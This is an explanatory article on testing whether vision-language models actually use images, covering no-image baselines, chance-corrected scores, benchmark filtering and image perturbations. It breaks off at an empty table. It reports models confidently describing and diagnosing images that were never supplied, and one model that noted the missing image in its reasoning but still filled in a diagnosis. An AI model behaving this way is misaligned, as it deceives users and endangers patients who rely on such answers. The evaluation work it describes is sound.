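# Testing whether vision-language models reason from the image: image perturbations and staged evaluation of visual comprehension

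## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what these tests ask

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. People use VLMs to pull figures out of scanned reports, describe photographs and solve geometry problems from diagrams. Evaluators usually test VLMs with visual question answering. They give the model an image and a written question, then compare its answer with a known correct one. The model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly.

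Accuracy alone does not show how a model reached its answer. A model can answer correctly without using the image, or give a wrong answer even though it read the image correctly. Evaluators try to tell these cases apart by removing, damaging or editing the image, having the model describe it before answering, or presenting the same problem as text.

In one example from *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a bar chart shows A at 37 and B at 52, and the question asks for their sum, 89. Even this simple question requires several skills. *ChartProbe* (2026), a diagnostic study of chart questions, separates reading the plotted elements, matching them to their labels, and doing a one-step calculation. Here, that means judging the two bars' heights against the axis, identifying which bar is A, and adding the values. *Prism* (Qiao, Duan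 and colleagues, 2024) uses only two categories: perception, which is extracting the necessary information from the image, and reasoning, which is producing an answer from that information.

Models still have trouble reading charts. In July 2026, Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026, *Chartography*) tested 30 configurations of leading models on 100 charts from professional practice, such as survival curves and contour maps. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, got 45.0% right, although leading models score 80–90% on older chart tests. Failures were concentrated in perception. The benchmark kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so 45% is not the accuracy to expect on everyday charts.

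Four other kinds of task are common in this field. MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions about general pictures, on topics such as the colour of an object or what the people in a scene are doing. MMMU-Pro contains college-level questions in subjects such as accounting, art and medicine, each with a picture and up to ten answer options. In diagram mathematics, the model is given a geometric figure or a plotted function and must find a length, an angle or a value, often with part of the data only in the drawing. In puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated rule is applied, and must apply the same rule to a new grid.

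### From pixels to an answer

The chart starts as a grid of pixels, which is often shrunk before it reaches the model because providers limit image size. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for the Claude models, a picture of 3840×2160 pixels shrinks to 2576×1449 on newer models and to 1456×819 on the rest. OpenAI lets the user choose a level of detail, and for GPT-6 Astra the lowest level fits the picture into 512×512 pixels. At that level, a chart 2,048 pixels wide shrinks to a quarter of its width, and an axis number 12 pixels tall shrinks to 3 pixels, too small to read.

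Next the software cuts the picture into square patches, 28 pixels a side for Claude and 32 for OpenAI's recent models. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. In the common method that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, the encoder flattens the patch's pixels into one long row and maps that row linearly to a first vector. A transformer then mixes information between patches, so that each vector contains local detail and some information about the whole picture.

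Many models then reduce the number of these vectors. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896×896 pixels into a 64×64 grid of 4,096 patches, then averages over neighbours to reduce the grid to 16×16. That leaves 256 visual tokens (tokens are the units a language model takes in; for text they are words or pieces of words). Each visual token covers a block of 56×56 pixels. If the chart's axis runs from 0 to 100 over 800 pixels, one token spans seven units of the axis, so a single vector may have to encode the difference between 37 and 40. For Gemini 3 and 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists settings from about 280 to 2,240 tokens an image and suggests the medium or high setting (560 or 1,120) for chart reading.

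A projector, usually a small network, then converts the visual vectors into the form that the language model expects. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole chain in three steps:

V = E(x),  Z = P(V),  p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

The encoder E turns the image x into patch vectors V, and the projector P turns those into Z. The language model f receives Z followed by the embedded question q, and assigns a probability to each possible answer a. In one such system, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. That system's language model was not trained on images, and it processes the projected patches as if they were words. Gemma 4 12B Unified, by contrast, has no vision encoder, and a linear projection sends 280 image tokens straight into the language model, according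 to *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

In most current VLMs, the image tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The vectors for the image therefore contain only information from the image, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*. The question about A and B, for example, cannot affect the vectors for the chart.

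### Where detail gets lost

In the best measurement so far, having too few tokens for the relevant region accounted for more of the failures that zooming fixed than losing pixels when the image was shrunk. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, collected questions that three open models of 7–8 billion parameters got wrong on the full image and right after zooming in on the relevant region. Zooming restores lost pixels and also spreads the region over more tokens. To separate these effects, they enlarged only the pixels that the model had already received, which adds tokens but no information. This fixed 47–73% of the failures even when the first pass had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, while the same treatment of a random region fixed 1–3%. At that level of shrinking, 23–50% of the failures needed new pixels, compared with 12–23% when the first pass had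 four times fewer pixels than the original.

Patch borders also make details harder to recover. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a grid of coloured cells and asked them to write it out as a matrix of numbers. They also trained a probe, a small network that tries to recover the cells from the encoder's output alone. The probe did better on cells inside a single patch than on cells split by a border. Presumably the same can happen to the top edge of a bar.

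The projector's effect is harder to judge. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, studied three open models, two of which cut 576 patch vectors to 144 or 64 at this step. They compared each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar vectors, before and after projection. Roughly half of the neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and nearly 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL. Yet Qwen2.5-VL's vectors were better at finding similar images after projection, so changing a representation does not always make it worse. The researchers also trained networks to reconstruct the original patch vectors from the projector's output. When LLaVA misread the fifth number in a photograph, patches covering that number were among the ten hardest to reconstruct. In Qwen2.5-VL, however, reconstruction errors showed no clear link to accuracy.

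Much of the trouble seems to come at the last step, when the language model has the information but does not use it. In the grid study, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35% of cells right on a three-colour 12×12 grid, about what random guessing gives, yet the probe on its encoder recovered every cell of a 32×32 grid. For questions about an object's colour, material or shape, Veikherman and colleagues estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It reports that models do much better on things that have names, even when their internal features hold enough detail about the nameless ones. The exact height of an unlabelled bar, for example, has no name. These studies tested fairly small open models, though, and a trained probe may extract information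 in ways that the language model never learned to.

### Three routes to 89

The first, intended route is to read 37 and 52 from the chart and add them. Models often write out intermediate steps like these before answering, which is called chain of thought. Here they might write "A is 37, B is 52, the sum is 89". The written steps look like evidence that the model read the chart, but they mix visual facts with calculation, and Wang and colleagues found that correct answers can rest on wrong visual facts. For example, a model that misread the bars as 35 and 54 would also get 89.

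The second route is to guess from the question. Suppose a question says that A and B are shares of one population in percent and offers four options, 45, 89, 130 and 210. A model can rule out the last two without seeing a chart, because a share cannot exceed 100%, and this raises its odds from one in four to one in two. The language prior is what a model can guess about the answer from the question's wording and general knowledge, without the image. It can be large. Lee and colleagues' system got 42.3% of MMMU-Pro right without pictures, compared with 12.2% for random guessing and 56.8% with pictures. On the related MMMU test, pictures raised its accuracy in accounting from 36.7% to 56.7%, as one would hope when the image contains the numbers. In art, it scored 63.3% without pictures and 56.7% with them. With about 30 questions per subject, the drop in art amounts to two questions, so the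 safer reading is that the pictures did not help.

The third is to recall the item. Many benchmarks use public charts and publish their questions with the answers. If those pages were in the training data, the model may be repeating the published answer when it produces 89.

Qiao and colleagues choose their benchmark by three conditions that rule out shortcuts. The questions must be unanswerable without the image, must not have been part of the training data, and must require both perception and reasoning. An evaluator can check the first condition directly, but the second is difficult to verify for a commercial model whose training data nobody outside the company has seen.

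### GPT-4V in 2023

These worries took shape when OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to accept images, in the version known as GPT-4V. The early results are now history and tell nothing about current models, but the pattern in them set the question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)*, built 656 test items by hand. On standard visual question sets GPT-4V did well, with 20 out of 20 on reading English text in images and 16 out of 20 on general questions. (Those are human grades. Automatic scoring gave it zero on the same two sets, because it answered in full sentences where the scorer expected a word.)

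The next tests were picture puzzles at about the level of a ten-year-old, in which drawings stand for numbers in simple equations. GPT-4V solved one of ten, although it was strong on much harder mathematics in text. In the example Wu and colleagues print, it misread the first equation and carried the mistake through every later step. It also found only 14 differences across ten spot-the-difference puzzles, where the task was to find ten in each.

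The same study also tested GPT-4V's general knowledge by pairing text questions with a plain white image. Fifty of the questions were about visual facts, such as the usual colour, shape or material of a thing. GPT-4V answered 49 of them correctly, although the image contained none of the answers.

### What each test would expose

Each change to the chart question separates the routes differently. In the table, the evaluator knows that the bars stand at 37 and 52.

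| Change | Model that reads the chart | Model that guesses | Model that recalls the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Loses its basis for an answer | Does as well as before | Still answers 89 if the wording is enough |
| Blur it until the bars are unreadable | Fails | Does as well as before | Probably still answers 89 |
| Redraw bar B at 61 | Answers 98 | Does not follow the change | Still answers 89 |
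| Ask for the bar values first | Writes 37 and 52 | Writes wrong or vague values | May write 37 and 52 from memory |
| Give new values as text | Answers correctly if it can add | Must now add | Must now add |

Removing the image gives the no-image baseline, which is the model's accuracy on the question alone. This baseline includes correct answers from both guessing and recall and does not distinguish between them. Damaging the image is a milder version of the same test, but the amount of damage needs careful choice because a lightly blurred chart is still readable.

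Of these tests, editing the image best reveals whether a model is answering from memory, because the edit makes the original answer wrong. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of original and edited images. One pair shows an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with a third leg added, and the question for both is how many legs the animal has. A model relying on general knowledge would answer two both times, which is wrong for the edited image.

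The last two changes are most useful when the model is wrong. If it writes 37 and 47 when asked for the values, it misread the chart. If it receives 37 and 52 as text and answers 79, its addition is unreliable. Two-stage evaluation builds on the first check by making the description a separate step before any reasoning. The checks do not always identify the cause of an error. Wang and colleagues found many cases in which a model extracted the right values and solved the problem when given them, but still failed when it had to go from chart to answer in one step.

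How completely text can replace the image also depends on the task. An ARC grid can be written as rows of digits without losing information, and adding the values of two bars in a chart requires only their heights. A photograph has no equivalent text version, so the model receives only the details that the writer of the description includes.

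## Checking that the task needs the image

Before testing how a model copes with a blurred chart, an evaluator should ask the question without the chart. If the model does just as well, blurring can hardly lower its score, and the steady score will look like robustness even though the model didn't need the chart. Tests that edit the image or first ask for a description of it have the same problem. The check takes one extra run per model and no image processing.

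### The no-image baseline and visual gain

The evaluator runs every question with its clean image, then sends exactly the same text again, with the same answer options and formatting instructions, and leaves the image out. The second run gives the no-image baseline. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, call the difference between the two accuracies visual gain:

VG = Acc_clean − Acc_∅

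Visual gain is Acc_clean, the accuracy with undamaged images, minus Acc_∅, the baseline accuracy without images. Across nine open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, it averaged 46.7 points on 869 questions from MMBench and 11.9 points on 532 from the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro. Without images, average accuracy fell from about 88% to 42% on MMBench, but only from about 36% to 24% on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the MMMU-Pro images, a net 38 questions, so damaging them can lower its accuracy very little. When visual gain is this small, any measure that divides the accuracy lost to damage by it, as Saxena and colleagues' relative corruption error does, becomes unstable.

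A small gain from adding the image can mean that the questions do not need it, or that the picture or the problem is too hard for the model to benefit from it. Comparing the model's baseline score without the image to random guessing helps distinguish these explanations. A small gain over a near-chance baseline probably means that the model is weak, while a baseline far above chance means that the model can get some answers from the text alone. Both explanations seem to apply to the nine open models on MMMU-Pro, which score 24% without images, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Stronger models gain much more from the same benchmark's images (Gemini 3 Pro gains about 36 points on the four-option version), so evaluators have to measure the gain separately for each model.

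Some evaluators send a blank picture instead of none, which keeps the form of the input the same. The choice made a fairly small difference in the one case where both scores are available. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 17.5% of geometry questions correctly with the real figures, 9.0% with a grey canvas and 6.8% with no image.

### The *Mirage* study

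Much of the recent work on this check starts from *Mirage*, a Stanford paper (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) that tested whether leading models notice that an image is missing and how much of their benchmark accuracy remains without one.

Phantom-0 tests whether models notice that an image is missing. It contains 200 open-ended questions about pictures that do not exist, ten in each of 20 categories. A typical question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The models receive each question as plain text, with no system prompt and no hint that anything is missing. GPT-5 then judges whether the reply mentions the missing image or expresses any uncertainty. A reply that does neither counts as a mirage, which is a confident description of, or answer about, an image that nobody supplied. The mirage rate is the share of such replies.

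Every model Asadi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as if it could see a missing image more than 60% of the time on average. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations. The replies were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked about the same nonexistent tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of absent medical image, and its answers heavily favoured disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

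The rates may be somewhat too high. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the same judging instruction and compared its verdicts with human labels. The judge caught 96% of the mirages, but people agreed with only 48% of its flags. Their test included wrong images, and a model given one may be describing what it was shown. This can't happen on Phantom-0, so the judge presumably overcounts less there.

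Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the pictures or video frames. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them and called this ratio the mirage score. On average, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The score ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the high end.

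They add that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Counts elsewhere in the same paper contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, it got 37.9% right without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of questions about microscope pictures, it got 32.1% right without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a separate run, but the claim about every pairing is too strong.

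Asadi and colleagues then fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it beat all the leading VLMs in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

The human side of that comparison rests on only three radiology residents, whom Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited for *ReXVQA*. They answered 200 cases, and the best of them got 77.27%. The text-only model had also trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, while the residents had no such practice. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports without seeing the X-rays, and over a third of them test whether a finding is absent. A model can therefore presumably learn which findings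 radiologists usually rule out and what kind of wrong option GPT-4o tends to write. The experiment shows that a model trained on ReXVQA's questions can often answer them without the images, but it is much weaker evidence about how any other model reaches its score.

### How to word the no-image prompt

Asadi and colleagues also tried two ways of asking GPT-5.1 without the image. In what they call mirage-mode, they sent the usual prompt without mentioning that the image was missing. In guess-mode, they added that "the image has been removed for this question" and told the model to take its best guess and write down its reason. Accuracy was lower in guess-mode on all three benchmarks they tried. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, mirage-mode scored higher in 23, guess-mode scored higher in five, and they tied in two.

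They conclude that a model answering as if an image were present uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. That may be right, but the evidence comes from one model, and the added sentences changed several things at once. Benchmark makers often screen questions by telling a model to guess, and whether or not the explanation is right, this will let through questions that the model can answer without the image.

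Other details of the prompt matter too. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had seen material from the benchmark in training. Instructions about format can leave a model little room to mention that the image is missing. For example, the basic prompt in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a study of mirage detection, asks for an option letter and no explanation. Ahmed and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 44.7% to 89.9%.

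Changing one word in a prompt can determine whether a model diagnoses an image it never received. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose medical images that were described as attached but were missing. The prompts usually gave the patient's age, sex and race. When a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", Claude named melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude refused all 100 times. A similar swap barely affected GPT-5.4, which kept naming the same benign growth in over 60% of its replies. The models had to answer by filling in a form, and in 62 of the 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. Anyone scoring such output needs to check the diagnosis field, because that is what the next program will use.

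The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of the roughly 11,700 replies in Vohra's study, according to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026). Vohra warns against comparing this rate with earlier ones, such as the 60% in the *Mirage* study. Newer models may be better, but the form gave them an explicit place to report that no image was present.

For the no-image baseline, the evaluator should use the same prompt as in the normal run and remove only the image, without telling the model that it is missing. Neither run should mention the benchmark's name. The evaluator should count refusals separately, because they are scored as wrong answers and can lower the baseline even when the text is enough to answer the question. If a model refuses often, it is worth running the baseline again with the guessing instruction and using the higher of the two scores,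 since the aim is to measure how well the model can do from the text alone.

Adding an "I cannot tell" option is risky because a model may choose it even when it has a usable image. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) offered this option with an instruction to use it when unsure, and the open model Ovis chose it for 98.6% of the questions in a radiology set, even though the images were present and clean.

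### Correcting for chance

The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that a model answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly with the image and 50% without it. Its mirage score is 50/70, or 71%, even though it does no better than chance without the image. One of the study's three medical benchmarks, the radiology set VQA-RAD, consists entirely of yes/no questions in the version used, so lucky guesses account for part of its high mirage score.

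Ye and colleagues correct for this by subtracting chance from both accuracies before dividing:

ρ_blind = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

Here a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. For multiple choice, c is one divided by the number of options, averaged over the questions; for free answers, it is zero. In the yes/no example, ρ_blind is 0. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the visual benchmark BLINK and the multiple-choice part of the visual benchmark MathVerse have similar raw ratios, 0.83 and 0.85, but their ρ_blind values are 0.27 and 0.66. The formula works only when the accuracy with images is clearly above chance, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

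The same correction changes the interpretation of the *Mirage* study's results. Asadi and colleagues used a version of MMMU-Pro with 1,730 four-option questions, so c is 25%. The accuracies in the table come from their paper, and the last three columns are calculated from those accuracies.

| Model | Without images | With images | Visual gain | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
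| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 28.1 points | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 18.4 points | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 36.4 points | 55% | 35% |

After correction for guessing, these models keep a third to over half of their above-chance accuracy on MMMU-Pro when the images are removed. This is less than the uncorrected 70–80%, but still enough to be a concern. Free-answer questions don't solve the problem, even though guessing hardly helps on them. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on free-answer questions from a common training set when they removed the images.

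### Removing the questions that do not need the image

MMMU-Pro and MMStar, another general benchmark, exclude questions that text-only models could answer when the benchmarks were built. The table shows how much less effective this filtering has become for MMMU-Pro. It removed only questions that models could guess at the time, and later models know more and may have seen the published questions in training. Low scores without images are possible, as the 6.6% on the benchmark Humanity's Sixth Sense shows.

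Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a procedure that filters the questions again at each evaluation. The evaluator runs all the candidate models without images, drops every question that any of them answers correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images included. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as candidates, this removed 75% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 77% in MicroVQA.

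Lucky guesses explain a large part of those figures. (This arithmetic is again not in the paper.) A model that guesses at random among four options misses a question 75% of the time. Three such models all miss it with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so B-Clean would remove 58% of the questions even if every model could only guess without the images. With five options, as on the two biomedical sets, it would remove 49%. The actual removal rates are higher than these by about 17 points on MMMU-Pro and 25 to 28 points on the biomedical sets.

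The remaining questions are also unrepresentative. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% right with the images, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. If its wrong answers without images had been random, it would have scored at least 20% on a fresh attempt. More likely, the filter keeps questions whose wording leads the model to a particular wrong option, and seeing the image does not always correct this. The gap is only 11 questions out of 240, so chance may have contributed. Asadi and colleagues report that cleaning changed the ranking of models on two benchmarks, but the models that swapped places ended up only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to say which is better. They warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that took no part in the cleaning.

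A gentler filter would ask each question several times without the image, reshuffling the options, and remove it only if a model is right nearly every time. With four options, a random guesser has a 1 in 64 chance of answering a question correctly at least four times out of five, so filtering with three such guessers would remove under 5% of the benchmark instead of 58%. The filter would still remove some good questions when a model's arbitrary but consistent preference happens to be for the correct option.

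### Why models answer without the image

Published reactions to the *Mirage* study have mostly accepted its main finding, and no direct rebuttal seems to have appeared. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus took the chest X-ray result as a sign that something is deeply wrong. The disagreements are about how to measure mirages and what causes them.

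In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, while the image was present. A model's output can't directly show that it is ignoring the image, so they labelled replies by comparing them with what the model said without it. A reply was mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in very similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it could not answer. They paired different wordings of the same question about the same image whose replies got different labels, then trained probes to predict the label from the activations. On VQA-RAD, linear probes of the models' main internal state were right 75% and 72% of the time, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier that saw only the text of the replies.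 On the other two benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probes' advantage over the text classifier was sometimes only one to three percentage points.

Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD. That result is partly circular, because the label depends on whether the replies with and without the image are similar, and similar replies should have similar activations.

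Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two kinds. With textual biases, the model answers from the wording alone. With spurious images, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that, in which case cleaning up the questions would not help. To measure how much the wording offers, they compare the probability of the correct answer a* given the question Q with its probability given only "What is the answer?", written Q_∅, both without the image:

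PHI(Q) = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q_∅)

For Ovis, this Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, meaning that the question typically tripled the probability of the right answer. It averaged −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the right answer less likely. VQA-RAD questions still produced many mirages, which fits the idea of spurious images. The researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis and have not tested it causally. Hao and Floresca object to the labels themselves, since two identical replies may only mean that the model's prior guess happens to match the image. Evaluators can use PHI without accepting either view, as a finer-grained no-image baseline for models that expose their probabilities.

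Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to training. Models learn by minimising a loss that is large when they give the correct answer a low probability. Compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores images altogether. The difference in their average loss is

L_text − L_best = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Conditional mutual information measures how much the image V reduces uncertainty about the answer A once the question Q is known. It equals H(A | Q), the uncertainty given the question alone, minus H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty given both the question and the image. If the question's wording nearly determines the answer, the difference is small and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. Suppose "yes" is right for 90% of some type of question and the image always determines the answer. Ignoring the image then adds 0.33 to the loss per question,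 compared with 1.39 when four options are equally likely. But images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, so the penalty for ignoring them must be substantial in some domains.

Their other point seems stronger. Ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't teach a model how to handle them. They suppose that the model answers as if it had seen the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. That would explain the bias towards disease, because the medical images in collections tend to show something abnormal.

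They therefore trained models to say when an image did not support an answer. Each training question appeared with its own image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from another domain, and the model was supposed to decline to answer in the last three cases. An earlier training stage taught the model to match questions with their images. Over 15 training runs on ten base models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same domain. Such an image might be another patient's X-ray, which the model has to read to notice the mismatch.

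Most of the improvement came from the examples of bad images. Without them, the matching stage alone tended to raise the mirage rate, and teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left it at 77%. The full training also reduced the mirage rate on MMStar from 38.0% to 5.2%, with accuracy unchanged. However, trained models also declined to answer more often when the image was valid. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 2.6% of valid images before training and 14.8% after, and one run on InternVL3-8B reached 44.3% and lost 17 points of accuracy.

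Training can also mislead in the opposite direction, by raising scores with images when the model has learned nothing from images. Ye and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers to geometry questions, once with the real figures and once with a grey canvas in place of every figure. When tested with real figures, the models trained on grey canvases improved about half as much as those trained on real figures at 3 billion parameters, and nearly four fifths as much at 7 billion. The smaller models kept little of their improvement when tested without images, whichever way they were trained. A rise in visual gain after training is therefore poor evidence that the model learned visual skills from the training images.

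Visual gain can also be misleading when a model declines to answer. If a model gets 55% right with images and 40% without, its visual gain is 15 points. If it is then trained to decline whenever the image is missing, its no-image accuracy falls towards zero and its visual gain rises towards 55 points, although it reads images no better than before. For such a model, a no-image prompt that doesn't mention the missing image mainly measures whether the model declines. Only a prompt that instructs it to guess can show how much the text alone reveals about the answers.

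## Choosing image perturbations and keeping the right answer unchanged

Once the no-image baseline shows that a task needs the picture, the evaluator can start perturbing it. The perturbation should make the visual evidence harder to read without changing the right answer. A slightly blurred bar chart still shows A at 37 and B at 52, so their sum is still 89. If the blur is so strong that the bars merge, nobody can find the answer, so a failure is no evidence against the model.

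### The families of damage

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the source of many of the operations in use today. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for testing image classifiers, and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each. Each kind imitates something that happens to real pictures. For example, Gaussian noise imitates the effect of poor light, motion blur that of a fast-moving camera, and frost that of ice on the lens. Where possible, they varied the corruption between images, so the fog differs from one foggy picture to the next.

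For VLMs, Saxena and colleagues extended the list to 49 kinds of perturbation. Of these, 42 have low, mid and high settings, and seven, such as flips and colour inversion, are either on or off, giving 133 versions of each image. The table groups the main kinds by what they destroy. Weather effects fit several groups, since fog lowers contrast and snow also covers objects.

| Family | What it destroys | Answers most at risk |
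|---|---|---|
| Noise | Fine texture, thin lines | Small print, materials |
| Blur | Sharp edges | Small print, counts of small objects |
| Compression | Fine detail, slight differences in colour | Small print, similar shades |
| Colour and brightness | True colours, differences in shade | Colours, chart legends, time of day |
| Resampling | Anything smaller than the new pixels | Small print, exact values |
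| Geometric distortion | Positions, angles, proportions | Left and right, lengths, angles |
| Occlusion | Everything under the mask | Counts, anything covered |
| Overlaid text | Whatever the letters cover | What is written in the picture |

### How the main operations work

**Gaussian noise.** The software scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, adds an independent random number to each value, and cuts off anything outside that range:

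x′ = clip(x + ξ, 0, 1),  ξ ~ N(0, σ²)

*RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of long visual reasoning, used noise at σ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. At σ = 0.2, a pixel value typically changes by 51 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Kang, Luo and colleagues describe this noise as clearly visible, though a person can still identify what the question is about. On a chart's white background, clipping removes every upward change, so this noise darkens the background by an average of about 20 on the same scale.

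**Glass blur** imitates frosted glass. It blurs the image slightly, swaps each pixel with a random one nearby, and blurs the result again. At the highest severity in YAMLE, a software package that adapts the ImageNet-C code, the settings are a blur width of 1.5, a maximum swap distance of 4 pixels and two rounds of swapping. Broad shapes and colours survive, but edges and letters become ragged.

Implementations of glass blur differ. The YAMLE code makes all the swaps in a round at once, so when two pixels are assigned the same partner, some colours disappear and others appear twice. The *GlassBlur* tool in the image-processing library Albumentations has a "fast" and an "exact" mode. Saxena and colleagues list only the blur width, from 0.5 to 1.3. If their swaps stay the same at every level, a weaker final blur hides less of the scrambling, which might be why their lowest setting reduced models'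 performance more than their highest.

**Elastic distortion** bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber. The ImageNet-C version first skews the whole image by moving three anchor points at random. It then draws a random horizontal and vertical shift for every pixel, smooths these shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together, and multiplies them by a strength setting. Each pixel of the new image takes its colour from the shifted position in the original.

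A higher severity level of this operation does not always move parts of the image farther. For an image 224 pixels wide, YAMLE's settings move the anchor points by up to 45 pixels at severity 2 but by less than 5 at severity 5. The calculated smoothed shifts at severity 5 are typically about two pixels in each direction, but they change over very short distances, so the picture looks crumpled.

**Resampling** changes the number of pixels. Pixelation, for example, shrinks the image by averaging each block of pixels, then enlarges it without smoothing. At a scale of 0.25, every 4×4 block becomes one flat square. On a chart whose axis runs from 0 to 100 over 800 pixels, this blurs a bar's height by only half a unit, but small axis numbers become unreadable, as they do when a provider shrinks the chart to a quarter of its width.

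Enlarging an image does not by itself remove any of its content. Saxena and colleagues' "upsample" operation, which enlarges images by factors of 1.5, 3 and 6, caused their largest losses on MMBench, but they do not specify in their list of settings how the enlarged image is then processed. If the software crops it to the original size, a sixfold enlargement leaves only one thirty-sixth of the scene, and the answer will often lie outside the frame. Anyone reusing this operation should look at the output images before interpreting the scores.

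**Compression** saves the image as a JPEG at a chosen quality, which discards fine detail within small blocks of pixels. Kang and colleagues used three quality settings and call the damage nearly imperceptible at 70, subtle at 30 and pronounced at 10.

**Patch dropout** hides parts of the image. Kang and colleagues divide the image into a 14×14 grid and fill a random 10% or 30% of the 196 cells (about 20 or 59) with mean grey. Suppose the chart question depends on four cells, one for each of the two bar tops and their two labels. The chance that all four remain visible is 66% at the lower setting but only 24% at the higher one. If one label is hidden, the model might still work it out from the other, but it cannot recover a hidden bar top.

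Terms such as "high severity" mean little without the settings they refer to. The ImageNet-C values here come from YAMLE's code for images wider than 64 pixels.

| Setting | ImageNet-C, severity 1 to 5 | Saxena and colleagues, low to high | Kang and colleagues, mild to strong |
|---|---|---|---|
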